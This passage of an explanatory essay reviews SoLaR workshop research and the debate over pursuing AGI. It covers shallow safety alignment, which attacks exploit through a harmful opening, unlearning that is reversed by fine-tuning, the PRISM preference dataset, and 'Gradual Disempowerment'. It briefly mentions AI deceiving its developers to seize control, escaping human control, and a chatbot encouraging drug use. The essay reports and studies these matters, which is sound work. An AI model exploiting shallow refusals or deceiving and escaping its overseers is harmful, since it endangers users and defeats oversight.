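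The image models that Qadri's participants judged in 2023 are long out of date, so the participants' specific complaints may no longer apply. The method does not depend on those models, and newer ones can produce clichés that are more polished and harder to spot.

### Peter Henderson: shallow refusals and weak contracts

Henderson, an assistant professor at Princeton University, works on machine learning and law. Companies can try to prevent misuse of their models by training them to refuse harmful requests and making users agree to rules. Henderson's work suggests that both protections are weaker than they look.

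In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues, including Henderson, compared safety-trained models with the same models before that training. They found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. After that, the two versions behaved much alike.

They then made the untrained version begin its answers with a refusal, and it became almost as safe as the trained one, because text that starts with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. Conversely, once a safety-trained model has written the opening of a harmful answer, its training does little to make it stop. This helps explain why quite different attacks succeed, including the one in Zou and Kolter's paper, which targets those opening words.

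The remedy was to train models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that the models learn to recover. This made them more resistant to several common attacks, but it does not remove the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a way around it. The paper received an outstanding paper award at the ICLR 2025 conference.

Removing the knowledge itself is also difficult. Henderson co-wrote *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, one of the SoLaR spotlights. The team found that a little further training on unrelated material could restore most of the hazardous knowledge that developers had supposedly erased from models. This fits with Ji and colleagues' poster on how easily further training undoes alignment.

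The legal work appeared in the same month as the workshop. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, considered what would happen if an AI company sued a user for breaking its terms of use, which typically forbid spreading disinformation or using a model's output to train a competing model.

A licence normally permits someone to use something the licensor owns. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't cover most model outputs or the weights, so it is unclear what the company is licensing. It could sue for breach of contract instead, but American courts sometimes reject contract claims that would in effect create a copyright where federal law provides none. Anti-hacking laws offer little more help. Companies had suspended accounts, but Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had sued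 for damages or an injunction.

If Henderson and Lemley are right, companies lose a tool against people who do real harm, particularly with downloadable models, where there is no account to suspend. Henderson and Lemley accept this loss, arguing that the same terms can deter honest research and hold back competitors, and that legislators should decide which uses of AI to prohibit. That is reasonable in the long term, but it leaves a gap in protection until those laws exist. Their reading of American law is also a prediction until courts rule on such cases.

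### Hannah Rose Kirk: whose ratings count

Kirk was a doctoral student at the University of Oxford. Her largest project, PRISM, had just received a best paper award at the conference, according to a co-author's post in AIhub's *#NeurIPS2024 social media round-up part 1* (2024).

Developers usually know little about the people whose ratings they use to train models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) pairs ratings with a detailed profile of each person who gave them. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples that roughly matched the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States by age, sex and ethnicity. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023.

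Each person first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI system. They then held up to six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening question, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation.

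A slider records how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues found in their 2023 poster that simple choices between two answers lack this information.

People disagreed widely, even about identical text. Three participants who asked whether God exists got the answer "yes" from the same model, and rated it 71, 17 and 17. Eight people rated the same cheerful greeting anywhere from 21 to 100. Across all such cases, the gap between the highest and lowest score from different people averaged 35 points. When one participant happened to rate the same answer twice, the gap averaged only 6, so careless use of the slider explains little of the disagreement.

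The choice of raters can change which of two models wins. In this example, half the population are men and the scores are invented.

| Average rating from | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 78 | 74 |
| Everyone else | 64 | 72 |
| The whole population | 71 | 73 |

A company will choose model A if it asks only men, but model B if it asks everyone. Choosing A instead of B gives men four points more and everyone else eight points fewer, and lowers the overall average by two.

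Kirk and colleagues ran this experiment with their real data. They repeatedly drew a group of participants, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the rest of the population. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Small groups also made worse choices than large ones.

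Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose models that suited the American sample slightly better on average than representative groups did, but non-white participants were worse off. Because the population is mostly white, the average can rise despite that loss, so a developer who looks only at the average would see an improvement.

Rankings also varied by location. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, the smallest Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because the leading models' ranks also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. Rankings varied by topic too, with Claude 2 doing well in open conversation and poorly on controversial subjects, and Zephyr, a small open model, doing the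 reverse.

American participants choosing between the most popular model and three others picked at random would choose the most popular one 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred one of the others.

Some of these preferences may have been about style. Participants gave lower scores to refusals and to statements that an AI has no personal opinions, and they liked longer answers, even though the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words. Such features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. A bigger limitation is that all the participants were English-speaking online workers and about 65% were white, so PRISM, though broader than the datasets it was meant to improve on, is far from representative of the world's population.

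A deeper problem is that what people like may not be good for them. Kirk and colleagues note that some people want a model to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. In an extreme case, Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy users rewarded a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Kirk and colleagues respond that developers should publish the disagreements before combining the ratings, so that others can question the choice. This makes the decision easier to see but doesn't settle how the ratings should be combined.

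Giving each user a model that fits their own preferences would avoid imposing one group's favourite on everybody, but could worsen the problem of harmful preferences. Kirk and four colleagues address this in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025), arguing that people's preferences change as they spend time with an AI system, so a system can score well by shaping what its users want. The rankings in PRISM have dated along with the models, but this problem grows as people use chatbots more for company and advice.

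### Common ground and disagreements

Kolter, Qadri, Henderson and Kirk all work on models that pass ordinary tests but fail with people the tests left out, whether attackers, residents of Dhaka or minorities hidden by an average. Kim fits this description less well because she is as interested in what a model gets right as in what it gets wrong.

The speakers differ on how much to trust the model and the person using it. Kim's conversational method needs a cooperative model and a curious user. Kolter assumes that someone is trying to attack the model, and Henderson's results suggest that a polite refusal is weak evidence of what lies behind it. A model that explains itself well could be useful to the student Kim has in mind and still be vulnerable to the attacks that concern Kolter.

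The speakers also differ on who should decide what a model may do. Henderson would leave many of these questions to legislators. Kolter puts considerable weight on companies' own safety frameworks, and he has noticed that customers mean different things by "safe". For example, a firm that runs a customer-service chatbot doesn't want it writing code. This is closer to Kirk's position than one might expect from a security researcher, though his example concerns paying customers and hers concern the public.

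Qadri and Kirk both consult the people a model affects, but in different ways. Kirk's participants rated answers alone, and their scores can be added up. Qadri's participants discussed history and power with one another, which may change what a person notices or objects to. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that group deliberation might lead to different results from asking people individually. They also call their own kind of participation "thin" because the people who supply the ratings rarely share in the profits.

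## The panel on whether to keep pursuing AGI, and the argument since

After Hannah Rose Kirk's talk, an hour-long panel discussed whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing language models that are "AGI-like, more capable and more general-purpose". According to NeurIPS, the organisers thought this timely because several leading AI laboratories were explicitly aiming for AGI. Earlier in 2024, a panel at ICLR had discussed how far away AGI was. ICLR's *Panel discussions* (2024) lists Yejin Choi, who was also one of SoLaR's organisers, and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio among its participants.

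The question combines improving models, making them more general and building AGI, which don't always go together. A model can get better at medicine without becoming more general, and a very general model may still fall well short of AGI. It is also unclear whose responsibility is at stake. A researcher choosing a project, a company planning its next model and a government deciding what to permit might each reach a different answer.

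NeurIPS lists a video of the panel but names neither the moderator nor the panellists, although it named all five people on the 2023 panel. Eight days after the workshop, the hosts of muckrAIkers, a podcast critical of the AI industry, recorded *NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped* (2024). They spent almost 17 of the episode's 86 minutes on the panel and called it "spicy", but their notes and the NeurIPS listing are not enough to establish who spoke or which side they took. Over the next few months, researchers and industry figures published or debated the main answers to whether to keep pursuing AGI, but these do not show what the panellists said.

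### AGI as a goal for research

In February 2025, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues published *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They start from the premise that a field needs goals people can examine, test and justify. They argue that AGI is not such a goal, and that organising research around it worsens six existing problems, which they call traps.

The first is the illusion of consensus. People use "AGI" as though they agreed on its meaning, so they never discuss what they want to build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to disputed terms in general. Arguing over "privacy" and "fairness", which are also disputed, has been useful because it shows where people's values conflict.

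They call the second trap "supercharging bad science". If nobody has said what would count as AGI, almost any impressive result can pass for progress towards it. They cite a team that took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether this resembled what people mean by the word. Researchers also tend to try many things and then present the result as if they had tested a single hypothesis from the start, which is harder to notice when the goal is vague.

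The third trap is presuming value-neutrality, which means treating a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Calling a system intelligent implies that some abilities matter more than others, much as calling a person healthy involves a judgement about how people should be.

The fourth is the goal lottery, in which luck or money decides what a field pursues. Sara Hooker, who moderated the 2023 panel, had argued that deep learning revived largely because the available computer chips happened to suit it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry more about incentives. OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which makes economic value the measure of success before anyone has shown that it should be.

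The fifth trap is generality debt. Software engineers speak of technical debt when a shortcut now means more work later, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the word "general" works as such a shortcut. They list eight meanings of the word, including handling many tasks, handling unfamiliar tasks and accepting many types of data. A developer who promises generality can put off deciding what the system is for. The system is also hard to test, because engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system meant for any environment has none. The last trap, normalised exclusion, concerns who gets to set the goals.

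Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing more specific goals, several at once, and giving other disciplines and communities a larger role in choosing them. If the field does need a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". But people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so the first trap seems to apply here too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that this goal at least makes it obvious that values are involved.

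A bigger difficulty is that a company could accept all six points, stop using the term AGI and carry on building more capable models. Vague goals can also be productive, since AI companies have made their models far more capable while disagreeing about what AGI is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are asking whether the goal is worthwhile, so this doesn't refute them, but their argument covers only part of the panel's question, and someone who thinks the models themselves are dangerous needs a different argument.

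### Losing influence without a takeover

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control even without misuse or a system that seizes control after deceiving its developers, the dangers safety researchers usually worry about. David Krueger, a SoLaR organiser in 2023 and 2024, was one of the six authors.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people act deliberately, by voting, going on strike or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these systems need people to function. An employer needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the need disappears, and people lose much of their bargaining power.

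The economy is their clearest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and customers earn money at their own jobs. Once AI does most of the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

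This could happen while people are getting richer. If an economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 12%, workers earn twice as much as before, but businesses will respond more to whoever controls the rest of the income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

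Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses reinforce one another, so even people who notice them may struggle to use the state to protect themselves. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the proceeds influencing politicians and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Better alignment of individual AI systems would not solve this, because every system could be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

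Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to more complex work. This is their answer to the objection that people have feared machines before and usually ended up better off. The argument draws on research co-written by Anton Korinek, who had spoken about economic disruption at the first SoLaR.

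*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different premise. It points out that this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. But mass unemployment could bring strikes, new governments or a collapse in demand long before people lost the power to act, and any of these might slow AI development.

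Others accept the danger but would deal with it at a later stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use to job losses and then to people who cannot afford to live. It concludes that managing this risk depends largely on how society adopts AI and on making sure people's needs are met. On this view, a government could let research continue, tax the profits and pay everyone an income.

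Whether that would work depends on whether citizens can keep political power after losing their economic importance. Countries that depend on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison. Many are autocracies, as one would expect from Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. This suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place early. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, and a government with capable enough AI might not.

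### The case for carrying on

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI companies, thinks continuing is the responsible choice. RCR Wireless reported a debate in which Ng called AI a tool that people can use well or badly and said "our ability to control AI is improving" every year. He compared this to building aircraft, where something occasionally goes wrong and engineers fix it. Bengio, who was also on the panel, called several of these claims "deadly wrong".

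The comparison with aircraft has some merit, since flying became very safe largely because investigators studied each crash. But people can still fly other aircraft and learn from a crash after it happens, which might not be true if an AI system escaped human control. The comparison also fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because there may be no single accident to investigate. Regulators inspect a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, so the analogy supports stricter checks on AI as well as further development.

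The expected benefits are the main reason to accept some risk. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), an account of a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, reports that some speakers thought gains in healthcare and fighting climate change outweighed the dangers. Others wanted more caution and more safety research. Choi, one of the speakers, favoured investing in a better scientific understanding of AI. At a summit in April 2025, according to TIME, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI could help conquer disease, but he also counted it among the world's huge challenges.

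Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would presumably ask why anyone who wants to cure diseases should not aim for that directly. The question is fair, and specialised systems have done well in parts of biology. But general-purpose models have overtaken many single-task tools, so specialised systems may take longer to produce cures, and people would also die because of that delay.

The other common defence is that someone else will build AGI anyway. The Davos speakers also discussed competition between the United States and China, which often comes up in this context. This defence holds only if rivals can build AGI, would do so even if the leading developers stopped, and would handle it less safely than those developers.

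The second premise may be partly self-fulfilling, since each developer may be racing because the others are. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both slow down, but each fares worst if it slows down alone. Both will then race, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. That is as good a reason to seek an agreement that binds both as it is to avoid stopping alone.

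Competition also weakens the third premise. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) contains notes on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether goodness can compete. Carlsmith discussed the "alignment tax", the extra time or money it takes to make a system behave well. A developer that spends this extra time or money may fall behind one that does not. A careful company could therefore win the race only by becoming less careful, which would make it matter less who wins.

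### Where the two criticisms meet

Critics who think AGI is a poor goal and critics who fear losing control can support similar rules. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who both worked on the north-star paper, joined other colleagues that month in publishing *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), in which they argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. According to All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, their definition of such agents begins with software that can make plans to suit a particular context.

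A limit on autonomy would also address one of Kulveit and colleagues' central worries. They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that don't, and a rule that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. They also want international coordination and regulation.

Their reasons differ, however. If an agent did all of a company's purchasing and never made a mistake, Mitchell and colleagues' worry about harm to users would carry less weight. Kulveit and colleagues would have more cause for concern, because every company would want such an agent, and people would no longer make the purchasing decisions. The two groups could therefore support the same law today but disagree about it once agents become reliable.

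They could also agree in criticising OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see this as a questionable aim presented as a technical milestone, while Kulveit and colleagues see it as close to a description of how people lose their influence. The groups differ more on forecasts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that stories about the future of complex technologies tend to blur hype and reality, and *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on such a story, though a carefully argued one.

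### From Vancouver to Montreal

The north-star paper appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference held in Vancouver that year. Four of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* organised the workshop that Schaeffer attended, which was held alongside the conference. One of the organisers wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision" for a world with AGI. The organiser feared that the event might backfire by giving the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation. A follow-up on culture, economics and governance was planned for December in San Diego.

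The third SoLaR took place in Montreal on 10 October 2025, at COLM, a newer conference on language models. SoLaR lists three invited speakers, down from five, and no panel. Yulia Tsvetkov of the University of Washington spoke on the safety and ethics of language-model agents in health. Golnoosh Farnadi, who works on algorithmic fairness, gave a talk for which the programme lists no title.

The third speaker was David Duvenaud, another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title of his talk, "Alignment is Not Enough: Anticipating Post-AGI Power-Seeking by Institutions and States", reflects that paper's claim that well-behaved AI systems would not be enough. It also connects AGI to a long-standing concern of FATE researchers, which institutions gain power from a technology. The panel's question was therefore still on the programme, though nobody was there to argue the other side. The call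 for papers also invited work on labour-market disruption and the philosophy of alignment. It is unclear whether a fourth edition took place in 2026.

Nobody has settled the panel's question. TIME reported that at the summit in April 2025, Hassabis put the chance of AGI arriving within five to ten years at 50%, and the speakers were split over whether to pursue it. In August 2026, when *Why do we need social singularity?* appeared, researchers were still debating how people might lose their influence.
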